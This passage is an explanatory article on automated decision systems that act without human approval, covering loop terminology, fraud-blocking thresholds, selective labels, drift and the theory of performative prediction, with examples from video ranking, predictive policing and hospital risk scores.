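# Automated decision systems with no human in the loop: prediction, continuous training and severe failures

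## What it means to take the human out of an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that takes in data about a case, predicts something about it, and chooses an action based on that prediction. Banks use such systems to block suspicious card payments, advertisers use them to bid for space on web pages, and hospitals use them to flag patients who may be developing sepsis. In some of these systems a person makes or confirms every decision, while in others the software acts alone and records what happened, and its next version learns from that record. Engineers, managers and lawyers describe the difference by saying where the human stands in relation to a "loop".

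A system has a human in the loop (HITL) if a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. It has a human on the loop (HOTL) if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The human is out of the loop (HOOTL) if the system decides and acts on each case with no person approving or supervising at the time. For example, a fraud analyst is in the loop if a payment stops only after they click "block", and on the loop if the software blocks payments while they watch and can release any of them. If the software keeps blocking payments when nobody is watching, the human is out of the loop.

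### Where the loop came from

In engineering, where the phrase originated, "in the loop" was close to a literal description, since the signal travelled around a circuit that included the operator's eyes and hands. Bekey (1969), in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, a tutorial written for NASA, treats a person as one element of such a circuit. A display shows the gap between what a machine is doing and what it should be doing, the operator moves a stick or wheel to close the gap, and the display shows the result. Research on these tracking tasks began with tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War and later covered aircraft, spacecraft, submarines and cars.

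As machines took over more of the work, the person's job changed from steering to supervising. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation, and later engineers arranged these degrees on numbered scales. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare two neighbouring levels of one influential scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that this one step changes the human's role in kind, because the computer no longer needs the human to do anything before it acts. If the analyst overseeing a system that blocks payments falls asleep, the system stops blocking them at level 5 but continues at level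 6.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the vocabulary into legal argument. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch used "human-out-of-the-loop weapons" for robots that select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction. It also included some on-the-loop weapons because it considered their supervision too limited to count. By contrast, the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons that a human supervises, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) points out.

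Managers use the terms just as loosely. Fortune (2026) described a field experiment in which 244 consultants used the language model GPT-4 to work on a business problem. All of them would have counted as humans in the loop, but the researchers found that they worked in three radically different ways.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read it as requiring a human to approve a decision before it takes effect. Article 14 of the AI Act asks for human oversight, which Baum and Laux distinguish from prior approval. They take it to mean a person outside the process who is able and prepared to correct it. A rule that applies only when no human takes part also gives companies a reason to include one. Courts must then decide whether that person played any real part in the decision, as a Dutch appeal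 court did in 2023 for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed.

### The trouble with the metaphor

Some authors would rather avoid the term "loop" when discussing decision software. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes back to the robotics diagrams, in which information travels from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors, completing a loop. In a loan decision, data come in from many places and a decision goes out, but nothing has to come back. Talk of a human in the loop then mostly serves to reassure, much as "greenwashing" does for polluters. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which discusses the US military, also attributes the phrase's appeal to its simplicity and the assurance people take from it.

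Wilson and colleagues do accept the process of learning as a real loop. They mean people teaching a model interactively, and they think such systems are nowhere near ready for consequential use. The point seems to carry over to software that retrains on recorded outcomes with no teacher present, because that software gets feedback through its data. They advise asking, whenever the phrase "human in the loop" appears, whether the human takes part in training or in decision-making.

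The standard definitions don't settle whether people oversee what a system learns from. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) has an unusually strict definition of a human-out-of-the-loop (HOOTL) system, in which the machine never queries a human and humans cannot intervene in its operation. The definition expressly leaves human input during training out of account. A system can therefore count as HOOTL even if fifty people check every example it learns from. Conversely, a person may carefully approve each decision of a system that retrains every night on data nobody has looked at.

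The timing of human involvement also causes trouble. Suppose an employee reads last week's logs on Monday, dislikes what is there and orders a retraining. Baum and Laux call this "asynchronous" on-the-loop control, because it can change how the process behaves in future. But it comes too late to help last week's customers, and by the definition above, every decision made last week was human-out-of-the-loop.

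Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on which of its decisions one means. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver's approval before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to stop it.

### From the input to the next model

A bank that screens card payments illustrates the whole sequence. The input is what the bank knows when the card touches the terminal: the amount, the shop, the country, the time and the card's recent history. The model turns this into a prediction, an estimated probability of fraud between 0 and 1. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) writes the prediction as R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that the outcome Y occurs given the data X.

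The decision threshold t turns the probability into a choice, here to block the payment whenever R(X) is greater than t. The action, which the customer sees, is the terminal declining the card. A label may arrive later. It is the recorded outcome that the bank uses to score the prediction and train the model. For a payment that went through, the label is whether the cardholder disputed it. Retraining fits a new model to the payments and labels that have come in since the previous model, and release puts the new model into use on live payments. A bank that keeps retraining and releasing models, whether every few minutes or every few months, practises continuous training.

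There are three places in this sequence from which the bank can remove a person.

| Place | With a person | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | An analyst confirms each block | The threshold blocks the payment |
| Feedback | An investigator checks that a disputed payment really was fraud before it enters the training data | Disputes flow straight into the training data |
| Update | Someone compares the new model with the old one and approves its release | The new model takes over on a schedule, or when it passes an automatic test |

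Removing the person from one of these places doesn't remove anyone from the others. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a system on F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. They report that it had saved 13 pilots. The decision is about as fully automated as a decision can be, but the system contains no machine learning, so it has no automated feedback or retraining. The reverse happens in active learning, where the software picks out the examples it is least certain about and sends them to a person to label. That person provides feedback but may never take part in a decision about a customer.

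The remedy for a failure depends on three separate questions: whether the decision was automated, whether the feedback was automated, and whether anyone retrained the model. If a fixed rule wrongly refuses benefits to thousands of people, someone has to change the rule. Restoring yesterday's version of a model that went wrong by learning from its own decisions may only delay the failure, because the same data will push the next version in the same direction.

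### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions suit this kind of automation much better than others. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains why with an example of two people making decisions about rain. One sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast. The other faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether dancing causes rain.

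In symbols, let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The value of doing slightly more of X₀ is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the action's direct value. An umbrella's direct value depends on whether it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the outcome, which takes causal knowledge to calculate. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the decision to take one requires only a prediction. A rain dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain, so its ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the decision requires only causal knowledge. In a pure prediction task, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella, the best choice depends only on forecasting an outcome that the decision does not change.

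Such a task requires a forecast that is close to the truth, but the model behind it doesn't have to describe the world correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a regression that estimates the weight of one variable as 1, give or take 0.001, and of another as 4, give or take 10. An economist who wants to know what the second variable does has to keep the estimate of 4. A forecaster may do better to shrink it towards zero, because it is so noisy. Machine learning methods choose how much to shrink by testing which amount gives the smallest errors on held-out data. The task is also attractive to automate because forecasts can be scored against recorded outcomes, and nobody has to explain why they work.

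The paper's real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it helps only patients who live long enough to enjoy the new joint. Among 98,090 recipients in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. The researchers fitted a model to about two thirds of these patients, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period. For the riskiest 1%, the paper gives 56% in its text and 43.5% in its table. In a simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million, but it also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

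The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused them, and counting those deaths would have brought the operation's effects back into the problem. The study was a calculation on past records, and surgeons kept making the decisions, so nothing was automated in the sense of the table above.

Many decisions that seem to need only a forecast also depend on what effect an action will have. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know whether this patient will do better with it than without it, which a forecast of how ill the patient will become can't establish. Liu and colleagues discuss a US programme that scored unemployed people by how long they would probably draw benefits and required those with high scores to attend training and job-search services. A 2003 evaluation found that the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services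 helped. Although the forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier models, they still didn't identify the people whom the programme would help most. Liu and colleagues note that one can defend serving the worst-off first, but that is a moral argument, and more accurate forecasts don't strengthen it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can forecast patients' outcomes well and still harm them when its forecasts guide treatment.

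Declining a card payment doesn't change whether the person holding the card stole it, much as carrying an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains. The comparison becomes less accurate over time, because thieves notice which payments go through and adjust. The model then changes the fraud it predicts, which theorists call performative prediction.

### Choosing the threshold

Within a pure prediction task, the threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Say that wrongly blocking an honest payment costs the bank 5, in irritation and lost fees, and that letting a fraud through costs it 100. Let p be the probability of fraud. Blocking costs 5 × (1 − p) on average, because it is a mistake only if the payment is honest. Allowing costs 100 × p. Blocking is cheaper when

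100p > 5(1 − p), that is, when p > 5/105, or about 4.8%.

At a probability of 3%, allowing the payment costs 3 and blocking it costs 4.85, so the bank should allow it. At 10%, allowing it costs 10 and blocking it costs 4.50, so the bank should block it.

The threshold is low, so most of the people blocked near it are innocent. At exactly 5/105, there are 20 honest payments for every fraud. The threshold is correct for the stated costs, so anyone who objects to it has to dispute those costs. If a wrongly blocked customer sometimes leaves the bank, and the true cost is 20 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 20/120, or 16.7%. The calculation also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model assigns a 5% probability of fraud to payments of which only 2.5% are fraudulent, the bank will block them at an average cost of about 4.88 each, when allowing them would have cost 2.50.

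A person can't do this arithmetic for every payment and doesn't need to. But someone still has to supply the 5 and the 100, which is a human judgement even when the system runs with no human in the loop.

### What the labels leave out

When a bank blocks a payment, it also loses evidence of whether the payment was fraudulent, because customers don't dispute payments that never went through. Suppose 1,000 payments in a day score above the threshold and 10% of them are fraudulent. The bank has stopped 100 frauds and 900 honest purchases, but its records show only 1,000 declined payments with no disputes. Some customers will phone, and a text message asking "was this you?" will identify some of the honest purchases and frauds, but only for people who reply. The payments that went through still get their labels as usual.

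The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which cases have observable outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases.

Retraining doesn't fix this, and it can preserve a mistake indefinitely. For example, a model may learn to block all payments at a certain kind of shop because 8% of them were fraudulent last year. If the thieves then go elsewhere and the true rate falls to 1%, allowing such a payment would cost 1 on average, while blocking it costs 4.95. The bank can't discover this because no payment from those shops ever goes through, so each new model still relies on the old rate. This is a simple feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's decisions change the data from which it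 or its successor learns. The usual solution is to let a small random share of suspicious payments through. If the rate were still 8%, each of these would cost the bank 8 on average instead of 4.60, so each label would cost it 3.40.

Liu and colleagues explain that estimating what would have happened under the other choice requires every kind of case to have some chance of receiving each decision. Human decision-makers provide some of this variation by accident. Judges disagree with one another, so a defendant whom one judge would jail sometimes comes before another who grants release. A fixed threshold gives every case above it the same decision, so the chance of seeing what would have happened under the other choice is zero. Replacing many inconsistent people with one consistent rule can therefore leave an institution with less to learn from, unless the institution deliberately adds some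 randomness. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw. The paper proposes using the experts' consistency to fill in part of what is missing.

Labels can also mislead when they are proxies, meaning easily recorded outcomes that stand in for the ones people care about. Many US health systems want to enrol the sickest patients in special care programmes, but widely used software ranks patients by their predicted medical costs, which are easier to get from billing records than need for care. Such a model rates a sick patient who spends little as healthy, and each new year of billing data will reinforce the error. Liu and colleagues think it unfair to blame naive programmers for this, since hospitals collect most of their data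 for billing.

A delayed label arrives long after the decision. In the joint-replacement study, the full label takes a year to arrive. With card payments, the delay may be a few weeks, until the cardholder reads a statement. A bank that retrains its model every night has to decide what to do with yesterday's payments before then. If it counts every undisputed payment as honest, it trains the model to classify the newest kind of fraud as honest too.

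Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that makes an old model less accurate. For example, some US courts use scores that estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. When a jurisdiction reforms its bail system or introduces services that lower the risk of rearrest, a model trained on data from before the reform will overestimate the risk. The legal scholars Koepke and Robinson called the results "zombie predictions" in 2018, a term Liu and colleagues repeat. Drift is the main reason to retrain a model, but retraining relies on new labels, which may be selective, late or proxies for something else.

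Even researchers who are enthusiastic about prediction insist that it is not enough on its own. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail that shares several authors with the umbrella paper, concludes that machine learning is valuable only if its users are clear about how predictions lead to decisions, specify what they count as a payoff, and estimate without bias what would have happened under other decisions.

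### When people recommend full automation

The advice about when to take the human out is fairly uniform. In *Automated decision-making*, Ivanov (2022) recommends it for quick, standardised, frequent decisions in a well-defined context where a mistake does little damage, and wants people to take part when a decision is complex, uncertain and ethically significant. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing for companies from the MIT research centre CISR, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk and reaches much the same conclusion. In *Managing AI Decision-Making Tools*, Ross and Taylor argue that a digital business makes millions of "micro-decisions" a day about single customers or transactions, far too many for people with spreadsheets, so managers should make "decisions about decisions" by setting the rules and parameters.

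The decision should probably also be reversible. A customer can retry a declined card a minute later, but someone jailed for a month can't get that time back.

Another argument for HOOTL is based on necessity rather than low stakes. Hobbs and Li think HOOTL may be appropriate where regular communication with an operator is impossible. Blue Polaris, a consultancy, gives the examples of an autonomous ship that will be out of touch for long periods and automated bidding, which has too many players and parameters for a person to follow. It says such systems are uncommon among its clients, which tend to be large, established and often regulated companies.

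This advice rests on little measurement. Ivanov's paper is conceptual, and MIT CISR drew on 30 interviews with executives. The reasoning also has a gap, because "a mistake does little damage" describes only one decision at a time. A single model repeats the same mistake wherever it is used, whereas fifty analysts would make different ones. Suppose a bank screens ten million honest payments a day, and an update that no one supervises makes it decline one more in every hundred. Even if each of those 100,000 errors costs the bank no more than 5, it could lose up to 500,000 a day.

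## Theory: what happens when a model retrains on data it has influenced

A fraud model that changes how thieves behave also changes the data its successor learns from. Since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern wrote about the problem, economists have worried about forecasts that change what they forecast. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues gave the problem a general form for machine learning and called it performative prediction.

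*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name "performative prediction" to the philosophy of language, in which someone who says "I apologize" is performing an apology, not describing one. The survey's examples show that a prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. A lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that names the fastest route after a concert may send so many drivers that way that the route becomes slow.

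### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Performative prediction replaces this source with a distribution map, a rule that gives, for each model, the data that will appear once that model is in use. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and let D(θ) be the data that result from deploying θ. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly θ predicts an example z. Repeated retraining is then

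θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ).

A model θ is a stable point if it already has the lowest loss on D(θ), the data that results from deploying it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data its own deployment would produce. An operator can test for stability by comparing all the candidates on one set of data, which it already has. Optimality is much harder to certify, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, because the operator would need to know how every other model would have performed if it had been deployed instead. Automatically retraining a system on its own records is therefore in effect a search for a stable point, whether or not its designers intended that.

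Retraining on data a model has influenced can leave its forecasts completely wrong every day. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats a small example from the 2020 paper, restated here in terms of traffic. Suppose a model forecasts the chance of a traffic jam tomorrow and is scored by squared error. If the forecast is above 1/2, drivers stay away and there is no jam; otherwise they all come and cause one. A forecast of 0 therefore produces a jam, and retraining on that day's data raises the forecast to 1. Drivers then stay at home, and retraining lowers the forecast to 0 again. The forecasts alternate forever, and the squared error is 1 every day, the maximum possible.

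The optimal forecast is 1/2, which also produces a jam but with a squared error of only 1/4. This road has no stable model, though. Retraining would replace even the optimal forecast with 1, because the data would show a jam.

### How weak the influence has to be

The 2020 paper proved that retraining does settle if the model's influence is weak enough. The condition involves three quantities. L is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. M is how much the slope of the loss can change when an example changes by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

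ρ = L × M / γ < 1.

The model's influence on the data must be small compared with the curvature of the loss. A small shift in the data moves the minimum of a sharply curved loss only a little, but it can move the minimum of a flat loss a long way.

The proof compares two copies of the system that start from different models. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance between their models to at most ρ times what it was. A copy that starts at the stable point stays there, so the other copy gets closer to that point every round. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. With ρ = 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds, more than a year for a company that retrains weekly.

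Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction* that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. Decision systems often violate the assumption that the model's influence is smooth. For example, a school might give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, or a bank might block every payment scored above a threshold. Such rules treat nearly identical cases on opposite sides of the line quite differently. A tiny change in the model can then cause a jump in the outcome, which no finite L can bound.

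When a model strongly influences its data, a stable model may exist but take too long to find in practice, even if the influence is smooth. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD problems, such as finding an equilibrium of a game, always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it.

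### A video platform that believes its own predictions

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes instead that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. His example is a platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch each video. It shows videos with high predictions more prominently, and people watch them for longer partly because they are prominent. The platform ranks the videos, adds the recorded watch time to the training data and retrains the model on it, all without a human operator.

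When the current prediction for a video is f, the average watch time is

αf\* + βf.

Here f\* is the stable signal, such as the video's quality expressed in minutes, and α is how strongly that quality affects watching. The feedback strength β is the number of extra minutes visitors watch for each extra minute the platform predicts. β would be negative in the navigation example, because recommending a road makes it slower.

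The platform trains its next model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. Engineers call such a penalty regularisation and normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise. For a single video, write m for the average watch time αf\* + βf. The new prediction a minimises (a − m)² + δa². The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). So

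next f = (αf\* + βf) / (1 + δ).

At a fixed point the next prediction equals the current one. Setting them equal and solving for f gives

f = αf\* / (1 + δ − β).

Each round multiplies the distance from this value by β/(1 + δ), so the predictions converge only if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. This is the same as the classic condition, because ρ = |β|/(1 + δ) here. For one video, the penalised loss has curvature 2(1 + δ), its slope changes by 2 for each minute of watch time, and the data move by β for each predicted minute.

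Take a video with f\* = 10 and α = 0.5, and start with a prediction of 0.

| β | δ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7.8 | settles near 8.3 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 5 | 11 | 18.2 | grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 6 | 8.1 | settles near 16.7 |

With β = 0.4, the platform's prediction settles at 8.3 minutes, and visitors do watch for 8.3 minutes. The prediction is accurate, but it equals neither the video's quality of 10 nor the 5 minutes that people would watch if the ranking had no effect. It reflects the platform's influence as well as the video, so it is not a measurement of the video alone.

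With β = 1.2 and no penalty, every predicted minute produces more than a minute of extra watching, and the predictions keep growing without limit. Real visitors can watch for only so many hours a day, so at some point the formula would stop describing them.

The penalty stops the growth, but it also makes the platform permanently underestimate watch time by a third. When the prediction settles at 16.7 minutes, the actual watch time is 5 + 1.2 × 16.7, or 25 minutes. Hardt gives a formula for recovering the stable point of the original, unpenalised problem, αf\*/(1 − β). Here it comes to −25 minutes, which satisfies the equation but is impossible because watch time can't be negative.

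Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the videos but not the absolute numbers. A second video with a quality of 6 and the same β of 0.4 settles at 5 minutes, so it stays behind the first, in proportion to their qualities. This holds even when influence dominates, as on a platform Hardt mentions where clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the predictions settle on the quality itself, but removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds. If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that their proportions then approach those of the stable signal for any positive β, unless they start out exactly opposite to it.

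All of this requires β to be the same for every video. Hardt also works out the case where β varies, in which the stable point need not follow the signal. Suppose the video of quality 10 has β = 0.2, while the one of quality 6 has a lurid thumbnail and β = 0.7. The better video settles at 5/0.8, or 6.25 minutes, and the worse one at 3/0.3, or 10 minutes. Both predictions are accurate, but the worse video ranks first. On a real platform, prominence probably does help some videos much more than others, so the paper's conclusion seems to overstate the good news about rankings.

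### Mixing models to reach stability

Farina and Perdomo make no assumptions about the distribution map. They give up on finding a single stable model. Instead, the system keeps its past models and picks one at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

An online algorithm updates a model after each new piece of data. Its regret is the total loss of the models it used, minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The algorithm is called no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if such an algorithm runs for T rounds, an even mixture of its T models is stable to within Regret/T on average.

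This works because regret guarantees already hold against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to the model is no harder to handle than such an opponent. The data from each round are also a fair sample of how people react to that round's model, so the sampling errors average out to zero.

In the traffic jam example, the model can retrain on every day so far instead of only the latest. Its forecasts then start at 0, go to 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, and approach 1/2. The squared error falls from 1 towards 1/4. There is still no stable model, but the mixture of forecasts becomes stable and, in this example, optimal.

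The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and that the operator will randomise over old models. It also requires an algorithm with low regret. The ones Farina and Perdomo use, including gradient descent, need a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with no separate dips.

Keeping the whole history also has a drawback when conditions change. The paper extends the result to populations that remember earlier models, but the standard of comparison is still the best fixed model over the entire period. If fraud changes completely halfway through, that model may be poor in both halves, so a system could match it and still perform poorly.

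The approach also helps when several companies influence the same population. An earlier result for this case applies only if the square root of the sum of the companies' squared ρ values is below 1. Four navigation apps with ρ = 0.5 each would not meet that condition. Farina and Perdomo's approach requires only that every company run a no-regret algorithm on its own data.

However, stability can take many rounds to reach. For a convex loss with gradient descent, the distance from stability after T rounds is at most 1.5 × GD/√T, where G is the steepest slope of the loss and D is the width of the set of allowed models. Guaranteeing a distance of 1% of GD takes 22,500 rounds, each of which deploys a new model to the public. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, had already separated updating a model from deploying it, since only deployment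 changes the data.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore judge a method by how many deployments it needs. Their example is a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their procedure deploys a model, measures the average slope of the loss on the resulting data, and uses that slope to cut away part of the remaining space of models. It then deploys a model from what is left and repeats the process. After enough cuts, it calculates offline how often the mixture should use each model.

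To get within ε of stability, the procedure needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with 20 parameters and ε = 0.001, that is about 140 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, which would take nearly four years at 36 a year. The paper also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for a model with a million parameters.

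The assumption of a convex loss can't simply be dropped either. The paper constructs a non-convex example in which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so these guarantees don't directly cover the systems behind most large recommendation feeds. Where the classic conditions hold, with ρ at most 1, the operator can average the mixture's parameters into a single stable model.

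### Patrols and urns

The results so far assume that the system receives data on the outcomes of all its decisions. A police patrol sees only the crimes in the area it visits, which is the same selective labels problem that banks have with blocked payments. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) studies how this affects software that sends patrols where earlier patrols recorded crime.

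The model represents the software as an urn of balls in two colours, one for area A and one for area B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour. The draw represents the decision, the find represents the label, and the added ball represents the retraining. All three steps are automatic in the model. In a real police force, officers choose whom to stop and what to write down, so human decisions affect which events become labels.

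Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 11% of its visits to A and on 10% of its visits to B. If patrols were divided in proportion to these rates, 11 out of every 21, or about 52%, would go to A. But A gains balls both because it has slightly more crime and because it gets more visits as its share of the urn grows. On average, A receives 52.4% of the new balls when it has half the balls in the urn, and 62.3% when it has 60%. Its share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the old ones, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to A.

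This long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. If we start with ten balls of each colour and ignore chance, the number of B balls would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before A received 90% of patrols. With rates of 20% and 10% instead, reaching the same split takes about 4,800 patrols. A system that trains only on recent records should get there faster, because old finds no longer dilute the new ones.

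Chance can skew the patrols much sooner. If the two areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split of patrols is equally likely. There is therefore a one in five chance that some lucky finds in the first weeks will leave one area with more than 90% of the patrols.

The correction discounts incidents that patrols discover, most heavily in the areas they visit most. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software counts an incident discovered in A with probability 10% and one discovered in B with probability 90%. On an average day it then adds 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.0099 balls for A and 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0090 for B. The ratio is 11 to 10 however the patrols are divided, so the urn moves towards the right split. Crimes that residents report don't depend on where patrols go in the same way. Ensign and colleagues find that adding these reports weakens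 the runaway effect but doesn't remove it without the correction.

According to a column from the American Mathematical Society, reweighting can't repair crime reports that are themselves distorted. The column describes a simulation in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac added arrests in the places that an algorithm had targeted, after which the algorithm predicted more and more crime there. The urn illustrates the problem. If officers record all the crime they find in A but only half of what they find in B, the corrected urn sends 69% of patrols to A. It settles at a ratio of 11 to 5, which correctly matches the rates at which crime is recorded in the two places.

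*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the general theory to cases where some outcomes are missing. It shows that retraining only on the outcomes a system observes can misdirect the model and undermine the guarantee that it converges. The paper proposes training for the worst case within a known range for the probability of a positive label, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable point. The method needs that range as an input, and a bank could estimate it from the suspicious payments it lets through at random.

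### Measuring the influence and judging the result

All these theorems take the strength of the influence as given, but for most real systems nobody has measured it. Hardt shows that, in his model, three successive predictions are enough to calculate it. The sequence 5, 7, 7.8 has steps of 2 and 0.8, and without a penalty their ratio, 0.4, is β. But if the public begins to tire of the video between the second and third rounds, so that αf\* falls from 5 to 4.5, the third prediction is 7.3 and the ratio is 0.15. The platform would then conclude that its influence is less than half its true strength. Hardt acknowledges that, without further restrictions, the method fails when conditions vary over time, and companies retrain continuously largely because conditions vary.

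Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, agree that measuring the influence directly is hard, so they measure sensitivity by the difference between a model's prediction errors on the data that two deployed models produce. Retraining with their method converges if this difference, multiplied by a setting C that the user controls, is below 1. An operator can calculate the difference for models already deployed, but the condition must also hold for the models that retraining will produce later. The operator can also lower C, which gives the data less weight in training. As C approaches zero, the model becomes perfectly stable because it ignores the data.

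A model's measured error can fall because people follow its predictions, even if those predictions are poor. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes repeated learning as a process in which the errors may shrink to zero or spread out without limit. It treats shrinking errors as the mark of a positive feedback loop, which arises when people follow the predictions closely. One of its examples is a model of house prices that learns from purchases it recommended. If buyers and sellers accept the predicted price, the model's measured error falls whether or not the price was sensible. The paper's experiments confirmed the theory only on two synthetic data sets.

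Even an accurate and stable model may be doing harm. Suppose a lender charges higher interest to people it considers risky. In one group, 5% would default at the ordinary rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate by raising the interest. If the model starts by predicting 5%, then 7.5% default. After retraining, it predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. The process settles at 10%, where the prediction is right but half of the defaults are caused by the higher interest it led to. Retraining will never reveal the problem, because the predictions match the outcomes. Farina and Perdomo point to constructed cases that are worse by the theory's own standard, in which the stable model has the highest loss of any model after deployment.

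Choosing the optimal model instead wouldn't guarantee a good result, because the loss measures only how well predictions match outcomes. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. If a student with a predicted 20% chance of graduating gets help and graduates, the school has succeeded, but the prediction counts as a large error in the training data.

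## Simulations of medical models that change the outcomes they learn from

A hospital's risk score has the same problem as the school's forecast of who will graduate. The score flags a patient as likely to die, the staff treat the patient more intensively, and the patient recovers. The hospital's records then show alarming test results followed by a good outcome. A model retrained on those records learns that such results are less dangerous than they are.

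A working hospital can't easily measure this effect, because it can't observe what would have happened to the same patients without the model. In a silent trial, staff don't see the model's predictions, so they can't act on them and the feedback never begins. Researchers therefore simulate the effect by taking old patient records, treating the recorded outcomes as the truth, and altering some of them by a fixed rule to imitate the influence of a deployed model.

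Clinicians still use most of these scores to decide whom to treat. But outcomes pass automatically from the records into the training data, without anyone checking whether the score affected them, and the model retrains on a schedule.

### How retraining can withdraw a treatment that works

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse what happens when a new score replaces one that clinicians already use. The old score prompts treatment that changes outcomes, so a new score trained on those outcomes underestimates the risk of the kind of patient the treatment helped.

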